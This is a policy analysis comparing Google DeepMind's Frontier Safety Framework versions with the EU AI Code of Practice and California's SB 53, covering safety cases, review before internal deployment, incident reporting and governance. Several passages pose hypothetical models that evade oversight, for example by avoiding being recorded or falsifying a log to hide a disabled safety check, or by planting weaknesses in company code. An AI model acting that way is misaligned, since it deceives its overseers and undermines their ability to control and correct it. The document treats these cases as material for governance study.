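A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and other dangerous industries have written them for decades. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Operators had to show a regulator that they had identified and controlled the major hazards, and could no longer rely on following detailed rules.

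Safety cases suit new technology, because nobody can write detailed rules for hazards that nobody has studied. But the organisation that wants to run the system usually also writes the argument, so the argument's reliability depends on the people who check it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review later found serious errors in its safety case, whose writers had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

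### How Google's procedure works

Google DeepMind requires a safety case for each misuse or AI research CCL that a model has reached. Staff develop safeguards and test them, for example by having colleagues attack them, and revise the safeguards and the safety case as results come in. A governance body then decides whether the case is adequate. After release, staff may update the case in response to monitoring, and any material update goes back for review.

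Suppose a model could do all the work of one of Google's research teams. Staff might restrict which systems it can reach, record what it does and train it to follow instructions. The safety case would have to consider whether outside attackers or the model itself could get around these measures. If monitoring later showed that the model had found a way to avoid being recorded, staff could revise the safeguards and submit a new safety case.

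Most of this procedure was already in version 2.0, which Google DeepMind published five months before the final Code.

| Part of the procedure | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CCLs that require a safety case | Misuse, which then included AI research | Misuse and AI research |
| Review must come before | General availability | Any external deployment and, for AI research CCLs, large-scale internal deployment |
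| After release | The case "will be updated" | The case "may be updated" if monitoring shows a need |
| Misaligned models | Separate safety cases proposed | Considered within the AI research safety case |

Google tightened the rule for external releases. Read literally, version 2.0 let Google give a model to a limited group of customers before the review, and version 3.0 does not. But Google no longer promises to update every safety case after a release.

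Google dropped version 2.0's separate safety cases for misaligned models, which were meant to show that deployment would be safe "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". Instead, it told staff to consider misalignment when they write a safety case for an AI research CCL, so this part of the safety case applies only to models that reach one of those CCLs.

An early draft of the Code could have influenced version 2.0. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comment until 15 January 2025, less than three weeks before Google published that version. But safety cases are much older than the Code, so Google did not need to learn about them from European regulators. For further reading on safety cases, version 3.0 refers to a research paper from May 2025, not to any law.

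### The Code's nearest equivalent

The closest match in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the detailed justification that Measure 7.2 requires for accepting a model's risks. The Model Report, which a signatory gives the AI Office for each model, includes this justification, the safety margin and an account of how the company decided to go ahead.

The justification has the main elements of a safety case: a claim that the risk is acceptable, an argument for the claim, and an account of what would invalidate it. A company with a good safety case could reuse much of it in the Model Report, though the two duties differ in scope and readership.

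Google writes a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL. For any other model, the test results are enough, because Google automatically accepts the risk. The Code requires a justification even for a model well below every threshold, although it could be short.

The Code also requires companies to show the argument to an outside reader, the AI Office. Google's safety cases go to an internal body, and version 3.0 does not promise to publish them or send them to a regulator. This is the biggest difference between Google's safety cases and those for oil platforms, where the operator has to satisfy someone outside the company. Measure 7.2 partly addresses this, but the AI Office does not have to approve the justification before a release.

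Google also wrote in version 3.0 that its evidence would help it detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". This was not in the procedure in version 2.0. It resembles the Code's requirement to state when a justification would fail, but Google did not use the Code's wording here or promise to list such changes in advance.

### Review before large-scale internal use

A company's engineers can use a model heavily for months before its public launch, for example to write code, run experiments or look for security flaws. A review just before launch would miss any harm done in that time.

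When Google announced the change, Flynn and colleagues wrote that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk" for advanced AI research CCLs, and that Google was therefore extending its safety case reviews to cover them. Version 3.0 adds that the safeguards for AI research differ from those for misuse because deployment leads to harm in different ways. A model that automates research could cause harm through Google's own use of it, without any outsider involved.

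In version 3.0, Google also began treating AI research partly as a threat to human control, rather than purely as a form of misuse, so a review only before public release no longer made sense.

SB 53 also covers internal use, in two of the ten items that a developer's framework must address. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Item 4 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Item 10 requires it to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

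Item 4 is the closer match to Google's new rule, because both require a review before either release or heavy internal use. But California's legislators defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so they needed a separate phrase for use inside the company. Google uses "deployment" for both, as in "large scale internal deployment". Neither text specifies how much use is "extensive" or "large scale".

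The law is also broader than Google's rule. If a model had reached the cyber CCL but neither of the AI research CCLs, thousands of Google engineers could use it every day, and version 3.0 would not require a safety case until Google released it. Item 10 would still require Google to explain how it manages any catastrophic risk from that use, whichever ability the risk comes from.

The Code covers internal use more generally. The acceptance rule in Measure 4.2 applies to both using and releasing a model, and Measure 7.1 calls for a description of how the company uses the model, including to develop and oversee other models. Neither measure makes large-scale internal use a trigger for a review. However, the recitals of the AI Act exclude a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's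 rights. A research model that Google never released might therefore fall outside the Act.

### How internal use entered SB 53

Google could have followed the bill while legislators were still writing it. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, lists four amendments to the bill between July and early September 2025. Three of them changed its requirements for internal use.

| Version | Requirements on internal use |
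|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | None. The bill dealt with whistleblowers and public computing |
| 8 July | Publish procedures for testing risks from internal use, and publish the resulting assessments |
| 17 July | The same, extended to "dangerous capabilities" |
| 5 September | Describe the review before extensive internal use (item 4) and the management of risks from internal use (item 10). Send summaries of assessments to the state in confidence |

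The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the first of these versions. The committee thought disclosure about internal use was particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

Legislators then gave developers more discretion. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that they replaced a duty to describe "testing procedures" for internal use with a duty to describe the developer's approach. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the move from public assessments to confidential summaries among several changes made to address opposition.

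The same amendments removed the part of the bill closest to a public safety case. Under the July text, a developer would have had to publish its reasoning for releasing a model, how it reached the decision and any limitations in its assessments. The bill's sponsors said this requirement came from the governor's expert working group, which had argued for transparency about safety cases. The final law requires only summaries of the assessments, their results and related steps. Google's safety case procedure therefore goes further than SB 53 requires on this point, except that Google keeps its arguments private.

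The dates make item 4 an unlikely source for version 3.0. Its phrase about extensive internal use entered the bill on 5 September, 17 days before Google published. Google would have had to notice the amendment, design a new review and get it approved in that time. The earlier version of item 10 is a more plausible source, because it had been public for eleven weeks. Google could easily have known about it, since it belongs to two of the trade groups that lobbied for changes, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. But that version concerned testing and disclosure, and did not require a review before internal use began.

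### Earlier arguments about internal use

California's legislators took the idea from an expert report, the June 2025 final report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. In a passage quoted in the committee's July analysis, the working group warned that capable AI systems might deceive people and get around oversight. It therefore considered oversight of internal testing as necessary as oversight of what a model produces for the public. It added that rules on internal deployment "are common for high-risk emerging technologies".

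Safety researchers had made similar arguments. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a long report on governing internal deployment that April. Shah and colleagues' example from the same month, a coding model that plants a weakness in its company's software, also concerns internal use.

The wording of item 10 even suggests that companies may have influenced the law. In February 2025, Google defined stealth in version 2.0 as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". The working group wrote of systems "circumventing oversight mechanisms" in June, and the bill used the same words by July. The phrase is common enough in AI safety research that California need not have copied it from Google, but Google used it months earlier, so it clearly did not take it from California.

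### Gaps in the internal review

Under the new rule, the review could come after the internal deployment it was supposed to precede. A model reaches the acceleration CCL only once it has sped up AI progress, and Google would probably have to use it on a large scale for that to happen.

Google has two partial answers to this problem. First, it assesses whether a model "will meet" a CCL as well as whether it already has, and it can set an alert threshold using information about how much its models are speeding up its own research, so staff could start a safety case early. Second, the automation CCL depends on what a model can do rather than what it has already done. But a model could do much of Google's research before it could fully automate a team's work.

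The testing schedule has a similar gap. Google carries out parts of its risk assessment at various points in development, but it ties the full assessment to external deployment and sets no deadline for completing one before internal use. If Google kept a model for its own researchers and never released it, the framework would not clearly require a full assessment.

The review also depends on an unnamed "governance function", and readers cannot tell whether its members are independent of the researchers who want to use the model. Independence matters more for internal use than for a public launch. Customers, journalists and outside testers can find faults in a released model, but almost nobody outside Google can examine one that only its staff use. The researchers asking for permission may also need the model to keep up with competitors.

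Google came closer to item 10 in version 3.1, by which time California could enforce that item. Google promised to periodically assess high-risk internal uses of models that reach the lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. This would cover some models that are good at evading oversight but cannot yet transform AI research.

### Two changes with different explanations

Engineering practice and AI safety research explain Google's use of safety cases well, and the law adds very little to that explanation. Google already required safety cases in version 2.0 of its framework. It also uses an established engineering term, while the Code describes a justification within a Model Report. Google's rule is stricter than the Code because an internal body must approve the argument, but weaker because it applies only above a CCL. These differences don't fit a company copying a legal duty.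 Other developers were also moving in this direction before the final Code. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" on the risks of misaligned models once its AI could do the work of a junior researcher.

The case that the law influenced the internal review is stronger but still modest. Version 2.0 did not include the review, and Google added it after both the final Code and the July text of SB 53 had appeared. But the review shares no distinctive phrase with either, and it covered much less internal use than California's bill did. Google also adopted it before SB 53 was binding. Nor was Google the first developer to treat AI research abilities as a reason for a written argument about misalignment, since Anthropic's earlier promise concerned the same kind of model.

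Google also gave a specific technical reason for this change, which it did not do for most of the others, and the reason fits its April 2025 research. Google and California's legislators were most likely responding to the same debate about internal deployment. The bill may have made the subject more urgent for Google, but the review would make sense without it.

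## California's ten required items compared with version 3.0

Two of the ten items that SB 53 requires in a frontier AI framework concern internal use. The other eight include incident response, outside testing and governance. If Google's staff wrote version 3.0 with the bill in mind, comparing it with all ten items should show that.

Gaps in a published framework are also easier to interpret under California's rules than under the Code. Google may give the regulator a fuller framework under the Code than it publishes. SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, allows a developer to redact its published framework but requires it to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Google mentions no redactions in version 3.1, the first version it published under this duty.

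### The ten items in three versions

SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each item, so the requirement is easy to meet. In the table, "met" means Google describes an approach to the whole item, and "partly" means it covers some of the item or makes it optional. Each grade comes with the passage that supports it. California might grade differently. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices the state faces.

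| Item in SB 53 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practices | Partly: security levels from RAND, a research institute | Partly: RAND levels, links to other companies' policies | Partly: as in 3.0 |
| 2. Thresholds for catastrophic risk | Partly: CCLs for "severe harm" | Partly: CCLs for harm "at severe scale" | Partly: CCLs and tracked levels |
| 3. Safeguards based on assessments | Met: response plans and safeguards for CCLs | Met: same | Met: same, extended to tracked levels |
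| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Partly: before "general availability" | Partly: adds large-scale internal use for AI research CCLs | Partly: covers "high-risk internal deployments" |
| 5. Third-party assessment | Partly: "may use additional external evaluators" | Partly: "external evaluations" where appropriate | Partly: as in 3.0 |
| 6. Updates and substantially modified models | Partly: "substantive revisions as appropriate" | Partly: yearly update, or earlier if needed | Met: adds a test for "substantial modification" |
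| 7. Protecting weights from modification or transfer | Partly: theft and leaks only | Partly: theft and leaks only | Met: adds "unauthorized modification" |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Absent: misuse incidents only inform reviews of safeguards | Absent: only the "historical incidence" of related events | Partly: mentions "response and/or reporting of incidents" |
| 9. Governance to ensure implementation | Met: a named council reviews implementation | Partly: "appropriate governance function" | Partly: one paragraph, no named bodies |
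| 10. Risks from internal use | Partly: monitoring of models that could evade oversight | Partly: same, but only as an illustration | Met: periodic assessments, controls on insider misuse |

One grade fell between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and the rest stayed the same. Four rose between versions 3.0 and 3.1. The grades are too coarse to show some progress in version 3.0 on internal review and yearly updates. But Google took the wording on updates from the Code, and research is at least as good an explanation for the internal review as California's bill.

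### No plan for incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury from a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

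Suppose a model that Google uses internally falsifies a log to hide that it has switched off a safety check. This could be an incident of the fourth kind even if nobody is hurt. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind suggests an automated monitor that might catch the model, but does not describe what would happen next, such as who would investigate, whether staff would stop using the model, or when Google would tell the authorities.

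The framework's disclosure section doesn't fill this gap. In it, Google says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That commitment depends on what the model can do, not on anything that has happened. Google also says its security measures may include detecting and responding to "suspected malicious activity", but this concerns attacks on its systems.

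How a framework treats incidents helps show which of the two laws influenced it. The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents, with deadlines of two to 15 days according to Kodama and Chen, but it does so in Commitment 9, separately from its rules on the framework. A company drafting from those rules could easily leave incidents out, whereas California's list includes them as a separate item. The item was not obscure, since CalMatters (2025) mentioned incident response first when it described what the frameworks must contain.

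### The councils disappear

Version 2.0 had a section called "Governance and Accountability", which gave three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was implementing the framework, which is very close to what item 9 requires.

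Google removed that section from version 3.0. An "appropriate governance function" now approves safety cases, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates. When the Future of Life Institute compared version 3.0 with the Code, it had to use the council names from version 2.0 to describe who approves Google's response plans and who oversees the process. It also found no mention in the framework of an internal channel for reporting concerns or of protection for staff who use one.

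Google still had such bodies. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Neither name was in version 2.0. Google may have reorganised, and leaving names out of the framework would save it from revising the document each time it does so.

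Legal caution could also explain the deletion, because a company that names a council in an enforceable document has to make sure the council does the work. But item 9 and Measure 1.1 of the Code both gave Google a reason to keep the section. The deletion is therefore evidence that Google did not closely follow either law when drafting version 3.0, though it may have given the AI Office the missing details privately.

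### California's definition and Google's thresholds

Item 2 concerns thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which California defines using figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Google uses no such figures. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had estimated the harm from CBRN scenarios using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" but still useful for setting priorities. Google could therefore have made a rough comparison with California's figures, although a precise cut-off would have implied more certainty than Google had.

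The two texts also measure harm differently. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. The expected harm is ten deaths, and Google would have to decide whether that counts as "severe scale". California's definition depends on whether an attack killing more than 50 people is a foreseeable and material risk, so the relevant number is 1,000. Conversely, a thousand separate ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, which Google could count as severe. California would count them together only if they formed a single incident.

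The largest gap concerns models that act alone. California's definition includes cyber attacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while Google's CBRN and cyber CCLs measure how much a model helps people. Version 2.0's cyber autonomy CCL was the closest match, because it mentioned "full automation" of attacks. Google dropped it in version 3.0, nine days after California's legislature passed the bill, although comparing the CCLs with the bill's definition would have given good reason to keep it.

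One change in version 3.0 moved towards California's definition. For misuse CCLs, Google now measures the added harm against a baseline without generative AI, whereas version 2.0 compared cyber uplift with the AI tools of 2024. SB 53 similarly excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". But researchers often measure uplift this way, so Google could have made this change without the bill. When deciding whether to release a model, Google also counts the availability of similar AI models in the release's favour, which departs from California's approach.

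### Outside testing without a commitment

Item 5 covers the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. In version 2.0, Google said it might use external evaluators if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a CCL. In version 3.0, it cut this to a brief mention of reviewing "external evaluations" as appropriate, and said it "may" engage outside actors where appropriate. Google did not commit to an outside check of its safeguards in either version. It came closest in version 3.0, where it listed bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, among the safeguards it might use.

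Google does more than this in practice. Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro, and the contents pages of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon list independent external testing and work with other third parties. SB 53 separately requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. Because the framework's wording is vague, California would struggle to penalise Google under it for skipping outside testing, but the wording doesn't show that Google avoids such testing.

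### How much the gaps prove

The obvious objection to this comparison is that SB 53 did not yet bind Google when version 3.0 came out. The bill had passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but it was still unsigned. Google could have read the list and decided to deal with it later.

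Google had enough notice of California's general approach. On 9 July, the day before the Commission published the final Code, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, announced the new transparency rules in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Google therefore had about as long to study California's plans as Europe's, although legislators were still changing the ten items in September. The main difference between the two is that Google had agreed to follow the Code.

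Google also did not fill the gaps before SB 53 took effect, and version 3.0 remained its current framework for another 15 weeks, until 17 April 2026. If Google was relying on the framework to comply, it had no described process for one of the ten items during that time. It may have published the missing material elsewhere or considered its general passages on monitoring sufficient. Either way, it seems less likely that Google was simply waiting for the legal deadline.

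The matches are even weaker evidence than the gaps. Version 2.0 already addressed nine of the ten items at least partly in February 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, so California's law cannot have caused that overlap. The legislature also wrote in the act that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice".

### Version 3.1 as a second test

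Google published version 3.1 after SB 53 took effect, so the objection about timing no longer applies. Several of its new phrases resemble the wording of the Californian law.

| Subject | Version 3.1 | SB 53 | EU texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | "internal governance structure designed to ensure the robust implementation of the processes" | "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" | Responsibilities at all levels of the organisation |
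| Model weights | "unauthorized modification" | "unauthorized modification or transfer" | A goal for preventing access and theft |
| Changed models | "substantial modification" | "substantially modified" | "substantial modification", for high-risk AI systems |
| Definition of a model | "wide range of distinctive tasks" | "wide range of distinctive tasks" | "wide range of distinct tasks" |
| Attackers | "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors" | "internal or external parties" | "non-state external threats, insider threats" |

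The governance sentence is the best evidence of Californian influence. Google DeepMind restored the "Governance and Accountability" heading that it had dropped from version 3.0, and the first sentence under it closely follows item 9. The next sentence, on allocating responsibilities across the organisation, follows the Code. Google seems to have written the section with both laws in mind. But the section is only three sentences long and does not restore the names of the councils.

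The phrase "unauthorized modification" appears seven times in version 3.1 and not at all in version 3.0. In several places, Google added it to an old sentence that had mentioned only theft. Someone checking the framework against item 7 would make this kind of edit, but so might a security specialist who hadn't read the law, because tampering is a standard concern in computer security.

The new Security Level 2+ was probably influenced more by the EU's Code than by California's law. It is meant to protect against the same two groups as the Code's security goal, and both texts use the phrase "non-state external". Google's examples of the extra measures include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. These examples make the framework much more informative about item 7, but Google says only that its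 measures "may include" them.

The remaining two phrases are weaker evidence. The AI Act also uses "substantial modification". Google's test determines when to assess a model again, whereas item 6 concerns when to publish a new disclosure. "Distinctive tasks" matches SB 53 exactly, but the European Parliament had already used the phrase in its 2023 draft of the AI Act.

Version 3.0 covers incidents more fully than before, but still incompletely. Google now says it tries to learn from its "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents", which implies that it has a process for handling them. It does not describe that process, define a critical safety incident or give any deadlines. It also does not use California's figures for deaths and damage, or set a threshold for crimes that a model commits on its own.

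If a developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 also requires it to publish a justification within 30 days. The list of changes in version 3.1 gives few reasons, but the justification does not have to be in the framework itself, so Google could have published fuller reasons elsewhere.

### Is this Google's SB 53 document?

Google does not seem to have publicly named the framework as its SB 53 document. The law's number appears in version 3.1 only in the web address of a link to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Google's staff therefore knew about a competitor's response to the law, but they did not describe Google's own.

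The Frontier Safety Framework is still the document most likely to serve as Google's frontier AI framework under SB 53. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, observes that Google does not appear to have introduced a separate compliance framework, as some rivals have. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks and does not require a particular title. The reviewer also noticed that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". That would suit a document meant to meet the whole company's legal duties, though Google could have had other reasons for the change.

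### A weaker trace than Europe's

Version 3.0 contains whole clauses from the Code, but no distinctive phrase that Google clearly took from SB 53. It never uses the term "catastrophic risk". Google also removed a governance section and a cyber threshold that it would have had reason to keep under SB 53. The rules on reassessing models and reviewing the framework would be very hard to explain without the Code, whereas SB 53 is not needed to explain anything in version 3.0.

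California's law probably influenced version 3.1, mainly its sentence on governance and its references to modified weights. But the borrowed phrases are shorter and more ordinary than those Google had taken from the Code seven months earlier.

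## Company practice as a source of both legal texts

Version 3.0 resembles the Code in many ways and SB 53 in a few, but these similarities do not show who followed whom. Google and some of its competitors had published safety frameworks before the first draft of the Code and before SB 53 mentioned frameworks. The lawmakers then drew on those frameworks, and companies commented on the drafts. Some of the shared content may therefore have come from Google or its competitors.

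### What Google had in May 2024

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already had the basic design. It set CCLs in four areas and planned tests that would give a "safety buffer" before a model reached one. It had five levels of security for model weights, numbered 0 to 4, and matched the upper four to a scale from the research institute RAND. It also had four levels of deployment safeguards. At the third level, Google would write a safety case, use it to set a target for how well the safeguards must resist attack, and release the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards met the target.

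Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework six months before the first draft of the Code and about fourteen months before SB 53 mentioned frameworks. So neither text can be the source of Google's thresholds, security levels or safety cases, although all three have counterparts in the Code.

### The Seoul commitments

Four days later, at an international summit in South Korea, Google and 15 other organisations each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were voluntary but covered much of what the two laws later required.

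| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The Code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels at which a risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards | Measurable risk tiers | Thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Decision to proceed | Only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold | Only if the risk is acceptable | Describe the review before release or extensive internal use |
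| Governance | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Define responsibilities at all levels | Describe practices that ensure implementation |
| Outsiders | Explain how, if at all, they are involved | Explain when their input informs decisions | Describe the use of third parties |
| Publication | Public, with exceptions for safety and commercial secrets | Summary, if needed to manage risk | Public, with redactions |

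The Code's drafters took both ideas and wording from the Seoul commitments. The companies had promised to be open except where this would be unsafe or would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) repeated those twelve words in its rule on what a company may remove from a published framework. The best evidence that Google copied from the Code is the long phrases they share, and by the same standard the drafters copied from a text that Google had already signed.

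One of the matches between version 3.0 and the Code is therefore weaker evidence that Google followed the Code. Both texts contain the phrase "external actors, including governments", which also appears in the Seoul commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cites the relevant Seoul paragraph when it explains its rule on outside input. Google could have taken the phrase from either the Code or the commitments. The Code is still the more likely source, because Google did not use the phrase in version 2.0, which it published just as the Seoul deadline arrived.

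### California's starting point

California's legislators acknowledged that they drew on company practice. In the findings of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks, but that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough. SB 53 therefore made such frameworks mandatory and standardised their contents.

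The law also lets companies keep shaping what it requires. A developer must describe how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so if leading companies agree on a new kind of test, other developers have to explain how they approach it. Developers can also include the information SB 53 requires about each new model in a system card or model card, technical documents that companies were already publishing with their models.

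Version 2.0 already covered most of California's ten items because legislators had listed practices that companies like Google were mostly following.

### What the companies had in common

METR measured how common these practices were by checking the policies of twelve developers for nine elements. It quoted the relevant passages from each policy.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
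|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

These counts come from METR's December 2025 edition, which includes version 3.0 and other policies that companies had revised by then, so the counts alone cannot show that company practice came first. But METR published its original comparison in August 2024, before the Code's drafters started work, and every policy in it already used capability thresholds.

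The counts are also a poor measure of how strong each commitment is. For example, METR credits Google with conditions for halting development, although version 3.0 contains no explicit promise to pause training.

Most of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover biological or chemical weapons and cyber attacks, but only those of Google and the chip maker NVIDIA list manipulation as a risk. An industry norm therefore cannot explain why Google added its manipulation CCL.

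### How companies took part in drafting the Code

The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. They began in October 2024, and the companies that the Code would cover had their own workshop that month, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). More workshops for providers followed. An initial public consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, so companies were one group among many.

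The AI Act required the drafters to take international approaches into account. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers to its stated sources. It also proposed that each company keep its framework up to date by considering other companies' public frameworks.

Company research affected which risks the drafters selected. One consideration in the second draft was whether existing work, by providers or others, had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. Google had published tests of persuasion nine months earlier. The draft does not cite these tests, but they were the kind of work that would have helped manipulation qualify for selection. Google's research may therefore have contributed to the legal duty that later led Google to write a manipulation CCL.

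### What changed after companies objected

The second draft was much more prescriptive than the final Code. It proposed numerical targets, such as spending, on average, 75% as much engineering time on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as on similar work for the company's largest project outside safety. It also listed detailed security measures and called for companies to reassess released models at least every six months.

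*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to all three. It argued that fixed shares of engineering time would lock in current methods, that security rules should specify outcomes, and that six-monthly reports would divert safety staff to writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies update their reports on a model only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

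The third draft, published in March 2025, moved in this direction on every point. The drafters removed the numerical targets, saying that companies could game them. They replaced the required security measures with a general goal and a list of examples, and dropped the six-month cycle. A company would instead update its report when a material change "materially undermines" its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The drafters said that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had worried about paperwork, and they reported a strong preference for assessments triggered by material changes.

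That trigger became the clause of the Code that version 3.0 reproduces most closely. Google copied it, but companies had wanted the rule. Copying it placed little burden on Google, since the alternative had been a fixed schedule.

The drafters did not name the companies behind each objection, so Google's part in these changes is unclear. Google preferred the final version to the earlier drafts, saying when it agreed to sign that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

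The Code went beyond what companies already did or were willing to do. The position paper argued that the second draft promised outside evaluators too much time, support and access. In the third draft, the drafters instead set out in more detail what evaluators should receive, and suggested that at least 20 business days would usually be enough for an assessment. They also kept the requirement to forecast dangerous capabilities, but let companies do so jointly.

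### Could version 2.0 reflect the early drafts?

Google published version 2.0 in February 2025, after two drafts of the Code had come out. If those drafts influenced version 2.0, finding a feature there would not prove that Google developed it independently of European law.

Most of the additions in version 2.0 came from plans Google had listed in version 1.0, six months before the first draft appeared. Google intended to consider protections against misaligned AI, to look at chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as well as biological ones, and to match each CCL to a level of security. It did all three in version 2.0.

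The source of the governance section is harder to identify, but Google's commitments in Seoul seem a better explanation than the first draft of the Code. Version 2.0 named three councils, while version 1.0 named none. The draft called for companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk to executives and the board, so it could have prompted the change. But Google had already promised in Seoul to assign roles and responsibilities, and version 2.0 came out in the month when the Seoul frameworks were due.

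One other possible trace is the term "situational awareness". The first draft lists it among dangerous capabilities, and Google used it to define its two levels for deceptive alignment. However, the term is standard in AI safety research, and the drafters dropped it from their list in December.

Google also left out much of what the early drafts proposed. The first draft called for a yearly assessment of the framework, but in version 2.0 Google promised only a "periodic" review. Both drafts called for estimates of when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Google gave none, although it had said in version 1.0 that it intended to work on forecasting. Both drafts also listed manipulation, which Google did not include.

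Google moved away from the Code's drafts on the timing of tests. In version 1.0 of its framework, it had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The first draft of the Code proposed something similar, with a fourfold increase as an example. Google then replaced its figures with a plan to test "regularly", although a company preparing for the Code would have had good reason to keep them.

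The early drafts therefore had little visible effect on version 2.0. Google's staff may have read them and decided to wait for the final text, a sensible choice while the rules were changing every few months. Either way, if a feature appears in version 2.0, that is fairly good evidence that the Code did not cause it.

### What company practice does not explain

The drafts also help to date the wording that version 3.0 shares with the Code. The drafters changed several terms between drafts, and Google's terms match the later ones.

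| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside a model's own tests | "Model-agnostic evidence" | "Model-independent evidence" | "Model-independent information" | "Model independent information" |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Conditions for proceeding | "Risk evaluation" | "Acceptance determination" | "Acceptance determination" |
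| Heading for checks after release | "Post-deployment monitoring" | "Post-deployment monitoring" | "Post-market monitoring" | "Post-market monitoring", in the text |
| When to reassess a model | At least every six months | At least every six months | When a change "materially undermines" the reasons for accepting the risk | When the justification is "materially undermined" |

The drafters settled on these terms in March 2025, and Google adopted them within six months. If they had been ordinary industry terms, the drafters would probably have used them from the beginning, and Google would probably have used some of them in version 2.0. In the last row, the final Code and version 3.0 both refer to a company's "justification for why" the risks are acceptable, while the third draft refers to its "reasons for concluding" that the risk was acceptable. Google's staff were therefore probably working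 from the final text or a late version of it.

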